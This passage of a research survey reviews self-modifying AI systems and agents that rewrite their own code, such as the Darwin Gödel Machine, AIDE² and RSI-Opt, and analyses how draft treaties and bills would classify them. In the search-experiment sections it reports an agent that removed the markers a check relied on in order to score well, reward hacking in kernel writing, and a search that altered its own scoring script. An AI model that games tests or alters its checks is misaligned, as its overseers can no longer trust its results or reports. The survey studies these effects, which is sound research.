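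Their model, Hope, combines two mechanisms, only one of which is self-referential. *VisionHOPE* (2026), which adapts the design to images, describes the self-referential mechanism as five linked memories. They store content, generate the keys and values, and control the learning rate and how much the model retains. The stored content and the rule for storing it therefore change together as the model reads, much as in Irie and colleagues' matrix.

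The other part is a chain of ordinary network blocks that update at different intervals. One might change every 16 words and another every 1,000, so a slower block may still hold something that a faster one has overwritten. These blocks change their weights during use by a rule that people choose, such as gradient descent, so this is ordinary training that continues after deployment. The outermost level of the system is still conventional training, with an optimizer such as AdamW.

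Hope is therefore self-referential in about the same limited sense as the 2022 matrix, but it is built for language. Behrouz and colleagues report promising results in language modelling, continual learning and reasoning over long texts. These overall scores can't show what self-modification adds, because Hope's slower memories could produce the same benefits. Measuring that contribution requires a comparison with self-modification switched off, like the one in the ProcGen games.

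Hope's self-modification also had to be limited in image models. The self-referential update hindered stable training when unrestricted, so *VisionHOPE* adds a scheme to control the step size.

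## Search experiments: language-model agents that rewrite their own code

Language models can write programs, including the programs that control them. An agent built on a language model includes ordinary code, called a scaffold or harness, that holds its prompts, tools and memory and determines what it tries next. A self-rewriting agent edits this code. The edited agent then works through a set of test tasks, and its score, rather than a proof that the edit is useful, determines what happens to it.

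The language model's weights stay the same. Ren and colleagues say scaffold changes are typically faster and easier to reverse than weight changes.

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) illustrate why they test rewrites instead of proving them useful. An extra tool for running tests can confuse a coding agent if the tool was designed for a different setup, even though adding it might seem sure to help.

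### An improver applied to itself

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023) begins with an improver, a program that uses a language model to make other programs better. Since the improver is also a program, it can work on its own code:

new improver = old improver(û, old improver, L)

Here L is the language model, and û measures how much an improver raises the scores of other programs. This is close to self-application, with code in place of a learned optimizer's weights.

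STOP assumes that a program that is good at improving other programs may also be good at improving itself, and later systems make similar assumptions. STOP also showed the model the source code of the scoring function, and found useful changes less often when the model saw only an English description. But a system that can see exactly how it will be scored can also find ways to raise the score without getting better.

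### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with a single coding agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, the program picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents that score well and have few modified copies. The chosen agent reads the records of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its own code. The copy then attempts 10 programming tasks, and if it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. Every copy that can still edit code enters the archive, even if it scores worse than the agent it was copied from.

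Keeping weaker agents proved useful. Two rewrites in the best agent's lineage lowered the score, and a system that kept only improvements would have discarded both.

After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned to view and edit parts of files instead of whole ones, and to make several attempts at a task and pick the best. A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

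Some of the measured gain comes from picking the highest of many noisy scores. On the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search, the best agent scored 38% and the starting agent 14%. On the full benchmark, the gain shrank from 24 points to 16.5. The rest of the improvement seems real, because it carried over to other models and tasks. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model than the one used in the search, the starting agent solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent 59.5%. The gain was smaller with o3-mini (23% to 33%) and when an agent evolved on Polyglot was tested on SWE-bench (20% to 24.5%).

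Testing also rewards agents for gaming the tests. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to evolve agents that would stop falsely claiming to have used their tools. One agent got a high score by removing the markers that the check relied on. A Gödel machine could have made this change only after proving that it served the original goal, but the archive favors any change that raises the score.

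### Scoring an agent by its descendants

An agent's own score may not predict well how good its descendants will be. Suppose agent A solves 40% of tasks and its two children solve 36% and 38%. Agent B solves 35%, and its two children solve 44% and 48%. The Darwin Gödel Machine would usually pick A for the next rewrite, but B looks like the better ancestor.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025), whose developers include Schmidhuber, would favour B. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), it uses a measure called clade-level metaproductivity, which combines the results of all of an agent's descendants. (A clade is an ancestor together with all its descendants.) The developers prove that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew the true value of this measure could simulate a Gödel machine. This makes sense because Schmidhuber's target theorem also counts the effects of every later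 rewrite. But a real system has to estimate the value from the few descendants it has already tested, so their proof guarantees nothing about any particular rewrite.

### Rewrites that reach the proposer

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a hand-written routine turns an agent's test results into an instruction about what to change next. No agent can modify this routine. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed this restriction in *Hyperagents*. A hyperagent is a single editable program containing a task agent, which performs the task, and a meta-agent, which proposes rewrites to both agents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) says that Gödel Agent, a 2025 system, also made its modification procedure editable.

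The change matters most outside programming. An agent that gets better at programming probably also gets better at editing its own code, which may not be true of one that gets better at judging research papers. Zhang and colleagues tested hyperagents on predicting which papers a conference would accept and on designing rewards for training a simulated robot. The median test score rose from 0 to 0.71 on paper prediction and from 0.06 to 0.37 on reward design. The original Darwin Gödel Machine scored 0 on both, but reached 0.59 on paper prediction and 0.35 on reward design once people had adapted its hand-written routine to each field. The hyperagents' lead over these adapted versions was not statistically significant, and their main advantage was that they did not need people to adapt them.

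Zhang and colleagues point out that the starting score of 0 on papers is misleading. The first agent failed because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning how to submit an answer.

### AIDE²: hidden grades and a human-built rival

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares an automated search with years of human work on the same kind of agent. All five authors work at Weco AI, which sells such agents, so they have a commercial interest in the result. Their system, AIDE², has two loops.

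In the inner loop, a research agent gets working code, a public score to improve and a fixed budget in dollars. It tries changes, sees how each affects the score, and submits one solution. The system grades it on private data that the agent never saw. An agent's overall grade is its average private score over tasks in machine learning, algorithm design and the design of other agents.

In the outer loop, another agent studies the earlier versions and their grades and rewrites the best one so far. If the new version gets a higher grade, the agent rewrites that one next. Every version has the same budget, so a new version can't get a higher grade just by using more resources.

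In the main run, the agent that proposed the rewrites was Weco's human-built product, which stayed the same throughout. It also ran on a stronger language model, Claude Opus 4.7, while the agents it rewrote ran on Gemini 3 Flash. The run was therefore more like Adam training a learned optimizer than a learned optimizer training itself.

The run produced 99 proposals in eight days, and the system accepted seven. The best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the human-built agent's 0.749. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites. Hiding the private grades seems to have helped, since across the three runs about a quarter of the rejected proposals that received a grade had beaten the current best agent on the public score but not on the private one.

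The final grade probably overstates the improvement, because the system accepted any increase, however small, and Srikanth and colleagues describe differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as within the noise. They therefore also tested the agents on four outside benchmarks: programming contests (ALE-Bench), machine-learning competitions (MLE-Bench), research code (FML-Bench) and a weather model (WeatherBench 2). Higher scores are better in every column.

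| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | FML-Bench | WeatherBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1,536 | 0.678 | 15.0 | 0.262 |
| After 47 proposals | 1,713 | 0.730 | 19.7 | 0.798 |
| After 85 proposals (final) | 1,790 | 0.722 | 19.9 | 0.793 |
| Human-built agent | 1,511 | 0.708 | 19.6 | 0.404 |

The improvement carried over to all four benchmarks, including weather, which none of the selection tasks resembled. The comparison with human work is less clear, because the final agent's lead on FML-Bench is well within the margin of error and even the starting agent matched the human-built one on ALE-Bench.

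Most of the accepted changes would look familiar to an engineer. The starting agent always built on its best solution and put its entire history into every prompt. The final agent switches among five strategies and uses short summaries instead of the full history. This made its prompts up to about fifty times shorter, which allowed more attempts on a fixed budget. The agent also gained a rule for avoiding solutions that had scored well by luck, but the rule never changed which solution it picked.

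One accepted change affected the scoring. The private scoring script for one task crashed if a single test case failed, and the final agent included a patch that stopped this. Srikanth and colleagues note that the patch repaired the flaw instead of exploiting it. Even so, the search had changed part of the layer that was supposed to stay fixed. The patch may account for some of the rise in the grade, though it could not have affected the outside benchmarks.

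They also measured reward hacking, which here means raising a score without achieving what it is supposed to measure. Agents wrote kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips, and saw how fast each one ran by itself. The researchers then put the kernels into real training programs and counted a case as reward hacking if the kernel crashed or lost more than half of its speed-up. The rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 32% for the final one, compared with 39% for the human-built agent.

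This is encouraging because nobody had selected for it. But there were only 38 cases. The rates correspond to 21, 12 and 15 of them, so the final agent and the human-built one differ by three cases. The measure also counts honest mistakes that make a kernel crash. Srikanth and colleagues can't say which rewrites caused the drop. One possible cause is a new instruction telling the model to prefer robust solutions because hidden data will determine its score.

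### OPAL and RSI-Opt: agents that rewrite optimizers

Some language-model agents now do the job of a learned optimizer. In OPAL, released in October 2026, an agent watches a network train and rewrites the update rule as it goes. *RSI-Opt* (Lu, Sun and Lin, 2026) explains that OPAL's agent remembers what it has done during a run but starts the next run from the same fixed prompt, so it has to rediscover any useful trick it found.

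RSI-Opt carries lessons from one run to the next. At 20 points in a run, the agent can inspect the training loss and rewrite the update rule. The network, data, loss function and number of updates stay fixed. Across runs, a second agent, the meta-agent, rewrites what Lu and colleagues call the policy, which consists of the first agent's prompt, a playbook of written advice, a library of optimizer code, and a schedule for the first agent's decisions. An archive keeps every valid policy, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Both agents used Claude Opus 5.5, and the search produced 20 new policies over five generations.

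The search used three training tasks: an image classifier, an image generator and a language model with 34 million weights. For each task, Lu and colleagues scored the improvement over a standard hand-written recipe by dividing it by how much that recipe's results vary from run to run. This can make small gains look large. With the final policy, the classifier's accuracy rose by 0.18 percentage points, a score of 1.1. The image generator's error fell by about 5%, a score of 20, because its results hardly vary.

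The next table compares an agent with a fixed prompt to the same agent with the evolved policy. The unseen tasks include three machine-learning tasks and three physics equations.

| Language model | Training tasks, fixed prompt | Training tasks, evolved policy | Unseen tasks, fixed prompt | Unseen tasks, evolved policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 10.5 | 14.3 | 5.2 | 4.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.3 | 14.1 | −0.4 | 3.1 |
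| GPT-6.1 | 9.9 | 14.2 | 0.8 | 4.3 |

On the training tasks, the policy helped all three models and brought them to almost the same level. On unseen tasks, it helped the two GPT models but not Opus, which had written it. Opus improved on four of the six unseen tasks, but its average score fell slightly because of larger losses on the other two. One explanation is that the policy mostly passed on methods Opus could already work out for itself. For example, 79% of the final optimizers produced with the evolved policy used a Muon-style update, compared with 35% of those produced without it. People invented Muon, so part of the gain came from applying a known rule more consistently.

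Some of the search's findings did come from experiments. One meta-agent trained a small image generator on an ordinary processor, found that Muon lowered its loss, and recorded Muon as a suggestion to test on the real task. Later agents tried it, and the score on that task rose from about 9 to 19. Lu and colleagues caution that they did not isolate the effect of this change.

There are also signs of overfitting. With Opus, the score on the training tasks rose at every checkpoint, from 10.5 to 11.5, 13.9 and 14.3. On the unseen machine-learning tasks, it rose from 8.7 to 9.8 after the first generation, then fell to 7.5 and ended at 8.2. The first generation had mostly written general advice, such as lowering the step size towards the end of training. Later generations kept adding recipes for the three training tasks. When Lu and colleagues ran the library's main optimizer without an agent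 to adapt it, an unseen image classifier reached 35% accuracy, compared with 56% for the standard recipe.

Lu and colleagues' study can't show whether it mattered that each policy built on earlier ones. To test this, they would have had to spend the same budget on 20 policies that each started from the original prompt, and check whether the best of them did as well. They acknowledge that they didn't run this comparison. They also found that one meta-agent had read the description of a task meant to be unseen. They excluded its policy and that policy's one descendant, but could not rule out that the information had spread through summaries in the archive.

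### Escher-Loop: optimizers that rewrite optimizers

RSI-Opt's meta-agent works from instructions that never change. *Escher-Loop* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lets the improvers rewrite each other. The system has one population of programs that solve a mathematical problem and another of "optimizers", which are programs that write prompts for a language model to use in improving other programs. An optimizer can work on a problem-solving program or on another optimizer.

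Scoring the optimizers is difficult because early programs are easier to improve than later ones. Escher-Loop therefore gives several optimizers the same programs to improve and compares the results. If one optimizer's new program scores 0.90 and another's scores 0.85, the first optimizer wins. Escher-Loop uses these wins and losses to calculate Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players, and is more likely to pick optimizers with higher ratings next.

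The set-up resembles the one Metz and colleagues used in 2021 to train a population of ten learned optimizers, but Liu and colleagues ran more controls. The table gives the average best score over three runs on two geometry problems. The kissing-number problem is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one, and the circle-packing problem is to fit circles tightly into a space. Every version had the same computing budget.

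| Version | Kissing number | Circle packing |
|---|---|---|
| One hand-written optimizer | 0.786 | 0.961 |
| Best evolved optimizer, frozen | 0.925 | 0.973 |
| Fixed pool of 50 hand-picked optimizers | 0.568 | 0.988 |
| Optimizers rewritten, but all rated equally | 0.811 | 0.969 |
| Full system | 0.963 | 0.987 |

On the kissing-number problem, the full system did much better than the version that rewrote optimizers without rating them, so the ratings helped. On circle packing, 50 fixed optimizers did as well as optimizers that rewrote each other. On a third problem, the hand-written optimizer reached high scores quickly, and the full system's best score was only slightly higher.

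The ratings measure how well an optimizer improves solutions to geometry problems, not how well it improves other optimizers. A new optimizer takes its starting rating from the optimizers it came from. So the ratings can't show whether the optimizers got better at rewriting each other.

### What people kept fixed

The systems differ in how much of themselves they can change, but people set the tasks and the scoring in all of them.

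| System | What it could rewrite | What people fixed, besides the language model's weights |
|---|---|---|
| STOP | The improver | Tasks and scoring |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's own code | Tasks, scoring, choice of parents, and the routine that says what to change |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The agent's own code | Tasks, and the rule for scoring agents by their descendants |
| Hyperagents | The agent's code, including the part that proposes rewrites | Tasks, scoring and, in the main experiments, choice of parents |
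| AIDE² | The research agent's code | Tasks, budgets, the rule for accepting rewrites and, in the main run, the agent that proposed them |
| OPAL | The update rule during one training run | The agent's starting prompt |
| RSI-Opt | Prompt, playbook, code library and decision schedule | Tasks, scoring, choice of parents, and the meta-agent's instructions |
| Escher-Loop | Problem-solving programs and optimizers | Problems, scoring and the rating system |

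### Whether a better agent is a better improver

For gains to speed up, an improved agent must also be better at producing the next improvement. Three of the studies tested this.

The Darwin Gödel Machine paper compares the full system with a version in which the original agent made every modification. That version's scores rose at first and then levelled off, while the full system kept improving. The improved agents were therefore better at making further improvements, at least in programming, where the task and the rewriting require the same skill.

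Zhang and colleagues tested this more directly with hyperagents. They took meta-agents that had evolved on tasks involving papers and robots and tested them in a new field, grading answers to olympiad mathematics problems. Each meta-agent stayed fixed, could produce up to 50 new grading agents, and was scored by how much the best one improved on the starting agent. The original meta-agent had a median gain of zero, while the evolved ones had large gains. A further control showed that nearly all of the benefit came from the evolved meta-agents rather than the accompanying task agents.

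This is good evidence that the ability to improve agents can itself improve and carry over to a new field. However, the starting grader scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, the same problem the hyperagents had had with papers. A meta-agent that had learned to fix formatting would make a large immediate gain that it could not repeat. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

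The AIDE² version is called the ignition test. The agent from step 47 of the main run proposed rewrites of itself, and for comparison, the human-built agent proposed rewrites of the same step-47 agent. Each set-up had three runs of 50 proposals, so the test used about three times as many proposals as the main run.

The average final grade was 0.780 with the step-47 agent proposing and 0.782 with the human-built one. Grades neared their final level after about 20 proposals with the step-47 agent, compared with about 40 with the human-built agent. That would be a large difference in speed if real, but Srikanth and colleagues consider the result inconclusive because each agent had only three runs. They say settling the question would require more runs and tests of every final agent on outside benchmarks, which would cost too much.

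The nearly equal final grades may also be weak evidence about how the two improvers compare. The main run ended close to both, at 0.778, so the tasks or the language model may not allow much higher grades. Such a limit would keep a better improver from earning a higher final grade, leaving only speed to compare. The test does show that an agent can beat its human-built rival on several research benchmarks without being measurably better at improving agents.

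None of these studies shows gains speeding up, and in the main AIDE² run they appeared to slow. Five of the run's seven accepted rewrites came in the first 47 proposals and two in the remaining 52. On each of the four outside benchmarks, the agent improved far more up to step 47 than between steps 47 and 85, when it got slightly worse on two of them.

The fixed language model may be one reason. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the model's abilities limit what the Darwin Gödel Machine can achieve, and suggested letting agents rewrite the code that trains the model. RSI-Opt's agents already rewrite the optimizer of a small language model, with 34 million weights, while it trains. But the agents do not run on this model, so improving its optimizer does not make them more capable.

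## Draft treaties and laws: what their wording would catch

Agents such as AIDE² rewrite the code around a language model without changing the model's weights. One detailed draft of a ban on superintelligent AI would exempt this rewriting because the weights stay the same. Another clause of the same draft restricts research on optimizers, which would include research on the far weaker learned optimizers that trained each other in 2021.

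The draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt progress towards AI much smarter than people. It has two versions, a treaty and an agreement. The treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published the agreement as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

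Both versions ban large training runs, allow small ones and restrict some research at any scale. Neither has a rule against self-improvement as such, so how they treat a self-improving system depends on definitions that MIRI wrote mainly with large language models in mind.

### Whether outer training counts as training

Article II of both versions defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", which include a network's weights, using "gradient-based or other search/learning methods". It defines AI as any computational system whose tasks require "cognition, planning, learning" or action in the world. A learned optimizer seems to fit this definition, since its task is to make other networks learn. Scher and colleagues concede that the definition of AI may be too broad and say it should exclude obviously safe programs such as spellcheckers, but they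 don't offer a narrower one.

Outer training optimizes the learned optimizer's weights, so it is a training run under Article II. The definition doesn't require a hand-written update rule, which the 2021 population lacked. The competition that copied the better optimizers in that population would count as a search method.

Which operations to add up is less obvious. Nearly all the computation in outer training goes into inner runs, which train small models that the researchers then discard. A developer would have a weak case for treating each inner run as a separate, tiny training run, because computing the outer update requires the inner runs. The definition also lists reinforcement learning and self-play, where much of the computation goes into producing experience for the system to learn from.

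It is also unclear whether to count the population's ten optimizers together or separately. They trained one another, so treating them as one process makes sense, but Article II has no rule for this. Counting them separately would divide the total by ten.

### How many operations the two runs used

Article IV of the treaty sets two thresholds, measured in floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). Runs below 10²² operations need no permission, and runs above 10²⁴ are illegal. Runs in between require a report in advance and may go ahead if the new international agency doesn't respond within 30 days. The agreement is stricter, because American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and its code may use only techniques on an approved list.

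Metz and colleagues' 2021 run used up to 120 million core-hours, or 4.3 × 10¹¹ core-seconds. If each core could do 32 operations per clock cycle at 2.5 billion cycles per second, or 8 × 10¹⁰ operations per second, the cluster could have done at most 3.5 × 10²² operations over the ten days.

Training VeLO took about 4,000 TPU-months, or 1.05 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds. At the rated speed of Google's TPU v4, 2.75 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, those chips could have done at most 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations.

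Real programs fall well short of these maximums because processors spend much of their time waiting for data. A program's utilization is the share of peak speed it achieves.

| Utilization | 2021 population | VeLO |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.5 × 10²⁰ | 2.9 × 10²² |
| 5% | 1.7 × 10²¹ | 1.4 × 10²³ |
| 10% | 3.5 × 10²¹ | 2.9 × 10²³ |
| 30% | 1.0 × 10²² | 8.7 × 10²³ |
| 50% | 1.7 × 10²² | 1.4 × 10²⁴ |

Scher and colleagues call 50% utilization "realistic but optimistic" for training on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Both Google projects trained huge numbers of very small networks, which usually use hardware less efficiently. For the 2021 run, 1% to 20% is plausible. If the assumed core speed could also be off by a factor of two either way, the total is between about 2 × 10²⁰ and 1.4 × 10²². The run was therefore probably exempt, though the top of the range is above the lower threshold.

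At 1% to 30% chip utilization, and allowing for chips half as fast as assumed, VeLO's training would have taken roughly 10²² to 9 × 10²³ FLOP. That range almost exactly matches the band in which a run needs a report or approval. The run would be illegal only if utilization reached about 35%.

Whether a training run is legal depends as much on what is counted as on the hardware. Moudgil and colleagues put VeLO's training at around ten times the compute used for GPT-3. The usual figure for GPT-3 is 3 × 10²³ operations, so VeLO's would be around 3 × 10²⁴, three times the legal maximum. That figure also matches what the chips could have done at full speed. Article II counts only operations "done", not idle capacity, so an inspector who multiplied chip-months by rated speed would wrongly declare the run illegal.

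The count also depends on numerical precision. Article II converts operations to a 16-bit equivalent if that gives a higher count, and ordinary processors usually train networks with 32-bit numbers. The drafts don't specify the conversion rate, but if one 32-bit operation counts as two 16-bit ones, the 2021 run would reach the reporting threshold at 14% utilization instead of 29%.

Any training of an AI that existed before the ban counts as post-training, which has a lower limit, 10²³. Assuming 10% utilization, a laboratory that continued training the existing VeLO for as long as its first run would break the law, while a new run of the same size from random weights would, oddly, only need approval. Under Article II, a developer who breaks these limits without authorization is also presumed to be trying to create superintelligence, whatever the run was for.

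The agreement's approved list comes closest to controlling self-application directly. Adam would presumably be on the list, but a learned optimizer might not be. If it were left off, nobody could use it as the outer-optimizer in a run above 10²² operations, though the list doesn't apply to smaller runs.

Somebody could repeat the 2021 experiment below that line without attracting attention. Both versions allow up to 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Those chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. The 2021 run took an estimated 1.7 × 10²¹ operations, assuming 5% utilization. Even at 5% of their 16-bit speed, the 16 chips would do that many in about 25 days.

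### A network that changes its weights in use

The self-referential weight matrix of Irie and colleagues is exempt because it is too small. Their networks had only a few million weights, and one graphics chip that does 10¹⁴ operations per second would need more than three years to reach the threshold of 10²² operations.

The matrix also raises a question about the definition of training that the other two cases do not. Finding its starting weights by gradient descent is clearly training, but the matrix then keeps changing those weights in use. Whether that is still a training run depends on what "optimizes" means, since nothing guarantees that the changes are improvements.

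If those changes count, every use of such a network is a training run, and a widely used model could become illegal just by operating. Suppose a language model does 2 × 10¹⁰ operations per word and rewrites some of its weights as it reads. It would reach 10²² operations after 500 billion words and 10²⁴ after 50 trillion. A lawyer could argue that each conversation is a separate run, far below the threshold, if the model discarded its changes afterward, but not if it kept them, as a system built for continual learning would.

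Kirsch and Schmidhuber proved that a network with fixed weights and a changing memory can produce the same outputs as a network whose weights change. A developer could therefore use the fixed-weight network to avoid the definition of training.

### Research on optimizers, with and without an exemption

Article VIII of the treaty applies at any scale. It restricts improvements to the "methods used to create frontier models" if they "would improve model capabilities or the efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use". Article II lists "optimizers" among those methods, along with "AI architectures" and "training algorithms". A division of the international agency decides whether to ban each kind of restricted research or allow it under monitoring.

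This clause catches the 2021 population, whose purpose was to produce better optimizers. It probably catches the self-referential matrix too, because that was a new architecture that needed fewer weights than the DeltaNet. But the clause depends on whether a method "would" bring an improvement, and researchers often run an experiment to find that out. Celo2 roughly tied with Muon in the closest comparison, so the answer would still be unclear after the experiment.

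The rewriting in AIDE², by contrast, is exempt from the research clause, because the treaty's list of methods leaves out "methods that do not change the parameters of a trained model, such as prompting". For the same reason, it isn't a training run. This holds even though the final agent used much shorter prompts, which makes AI more efficient to use.

If a search like AIDE² produced a better way to train large models, the treaty would restrict work on that method. The treaty would also cover RSI-Opt, because its agents rewrite optimizers. Article IX requires each country to set up a secure way to report and contain discoveries that researchers make by accident. An automated search could easily produce such a discovery.

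The agreement's Article VIII is much narrower and restricts only research that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or make the agreement harder to verify. It covers better training methods if they would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance" or "dramatically reduce the computational resources required" for such systems. The article no longer uses the treaty's list of methods, so the word "optimizers" no longer affects what it restricts.

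This version probably wouldn't cover the 2021 population, since the experiment showed no dramatic saving in compute. VeLO is harder to classify, because it needed less than a quarter of Adam's steps on about half of its small test tasks. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a fourfold saving on large models would have been worth more than a year of progress. Only testing showed that VeLO's gains didn't carry over to the largest models.

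Their commentary also makes it unclear whether the agreement catches AIDE². It calls for a prohibition on "all research that might make AIs more efficient to train", which is far broader than the article it explains and would cover all of this work. It also counts advances in inference, the running of a trained model, as algorithmic progress. That could include AIDE², although the article mentions only methods for training.

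MIRI's drafters have acknowledged that they don't yet have good answers about the details of Article VIII. Both versions let the head of the new agency change the research boundaries and compute thresholds immediately in an emergency, with approval needed after 30 days. Any conclusion about the current wording could therefore become outdated.

Scher and colleagues write that once an AI can substantially automate AI development, governments must control its use as well as its training. They acknowledge that their framework focuses on training, which leaves a gap that AIDE² falls into. They judged that, as of August 2025, existing systems did not obviously seem capable enough for this to matter, and AIDE² is only modest evidence that this has changed. But activity like this would be hard to recognize in their chip inspections, because it looks like ordinary use of a language model.

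### "No AIs improving AIs"

*A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, addresses self-improvement much more directly. ControlAI's later *The Direct Institutional Plan* describes it as a set of concrete policies for keeping people in control of AI. According to the blogger starship006 (2024), *A Narrow Path* has four safety conditions, and the first is "No AIs improving AIs". The others concern AIs that can break out of their environment, AIs without known bounds, and AIs with superhuman general intelligence.

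Taken literally, the first condition catches both the 2021 population and AIDE². It would even forbid training an ordinary image classifier with VeLO, because VeLO is itself a trained network, although training the same classifier with Adam would be legal.

The self-referential matrix is the most literal case of self-improvement, but it is harder to classify. A discussion of the plan gives the condition as "No AIs improving other AIs", which would exempt the matrix because it changes only itself. The shorter form omits "other", so whether it covers the matrix depends on whether an AI that improves itself counts as an AI improving an AI.

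In that discussion, a critic says the condition would be either too unpopular to implement or too weak to be useful. The reply is that a separate policy in the plan enforces the condition and has its own definition. That definition could well be narrower than the slogan, and would have to be for ordinary uses of AI in software development to remain legal.

### Bills in the United States and rules for companies

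The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced that September, defines artificial superintelligence by three characteristics. The system can work autonomously for long periods, it matches or exceeds people in most domains, and it may be able to "independently modify or enhance its own functions" in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human ...".

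A system must have all three characteristics or be easy to modify so that it does. The 2021 population changed its own functions more literally than most systems have, but it lacked the other two characteristics and had no way to evade control. The matrix does not qualify either, for the same reasons.

The bill would not make a system illegal even if it met the definition. It would set up a testing programme at the Department of Energy to help Congress judge whether superintelligence is coming and to prepare options for dealing with it, including nationalization. The programme's reports would also have to cover "automated AI development capabilities". Developers of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part, and could not release such a system otherwise. That threshold is nearly 60,000 times the estimated compute of the 2021 run, assuming 5% utilization. Violators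 would pay at least $1 million a day.

It is unclear whether this bill covers AIDE². Nobody trained the agent itself, but it runs on language models whose training may have used more than 10²⁶ operations. The bill defines an AI system as "a particular model, program, or tool", so the agent and its language model could count as one system or two. If they are one, a company that rewrites the agent might count as one that "substantially modifies" an advanced system, and would then have to take part in the testing.

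The bill's definition of losing control covers a system that "alters operational rules or safety constraints without authorization" and makes no exception for helpful changes. The final AIDE² agent's patch to a scoring script might therefore count, even though the patch repaired a flaw.

As of February 2026, AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) listed the bill as proposed and not enacted.

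Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a stricter bill in September 2026. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. The full text was not yet public when Axios published *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, has a definition much like Hawley and Blumenthal's but without self-modification. A system qualifies if it matches human abilities across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

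Neither the 2021 population nor the matrix comes close to this. AIDE² is narrower than a person, though the models it runs on may not be. The summary doesn't specify what "advanced AI development" includes, but if the pause covers research agents, AIDE² would have to stop. This uncertainty is serious because individuals could face up to 20 years in prison.

AI companies' own safety policies treat automated research as a warning sign. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published policies and lists automated AI research and development among the capabilities for which such policies set thresholds. These thresholds apply to what a company's model can do, so they don't cover small learned optimizers. AIDE², however, could provide evidence of what the models it runs on can do.

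METR also refers to guidance in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and in California's Senate Bill 53. The EU code's safety chapter applies to providers of models with systemic risk, which the AI Act presumes for general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. VeLO's training would fall below that threshold even if its hardware had run at full utilization, and VeLO is not a general-purpose model. With AIDE², the duties would fall mainly on the companies that supply the language models.

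### What each text turns on

| Text | 2021 population | Self-referential matrix | AIDE² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article IV, both MIRI versions | Probably exempt: below 10²² | Exempt by size, but use might count as training | Exempt: no change to "parameters" |
| Treaty, Article VIII | Caught: "optimizers" | Probably caught: "AI architectures" | Exempt: "such as prompting" |
| Agreement, Article VIII | Probably exempt: no "dramatically" lower cost | Probably exempt, for the same reason | Unclear: "training" in the article, inference in the notes |
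| *A Narrow Path*, first condition | Caught: "AIs improving AIs" | Unclear: "other" in one form only | Caught: "AIs improving AIs" |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Exempt: below 10²⁶ | Exempt: below 10²⁶ | Unclear: "model, program, or tool" |
| Sanders and Casar's summary | Exempt: no "broad range" of abilities | Exempt, for the same reason | Unclear: "advanced AI development" |
| EU code, safety chapter | Exempt: below 10²⁵ | Exempt: below 10²⁵ | Applies mainly to the model's supplier |

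Rules based on size exempt the two older systems and are hard to apply to AIDE², because its search trains no model. Article VIII of the treaty depends on what the research would achieve. It covers learned optimizers whether they train themselves or are trained by another optimizer, such as Adam. Sanders and Casar's ban depends on what a finished system can do.

Only *A Narrow Path* would forbid self-improvement as such, and its condition would also cover more ordinary work than any other draft's. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill mentions self-improvement, but only as one part of a definition that triggers no ban. The Institute for Security and Technology, whose *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* is a project to develop thresholds for self-improving systems, says there is still no consensus on which signals should lead to closer monitoring or a pause.

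## Which property a ban's definition could turn on

The drafts classify the same systems differently because each uses a different property to define what is banned. Which property works best depends on the ban's purpose. If the purpose is to stop AI progress from becoming too fast for people to control, the main target is a laboratory whose models do much of the research on their own successors, and a search like AIDE² is a borderline case. Tuning Adam's step size and using a language model that learns a task from examples in its prompt should both stay legal. The 2021 population and the self-referential weight matrix are harmless as they stand, but there are serious arguments for covering them anyway.

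The table applies five properties, read literally, to these six cases.

| Case | Self-referential structure | Product improves the process that made it | Small fixed layer | Measured acceleration of AI research | Scale or generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned Adam | No | No | No | No | Only if it trains a large model |
| 2021 population | Yes, as a group | Yes | No | No, it sped up only its own training | No |
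| Self-referential matrix | Yes | No | Only where selection replaces gradient descent | No | No |
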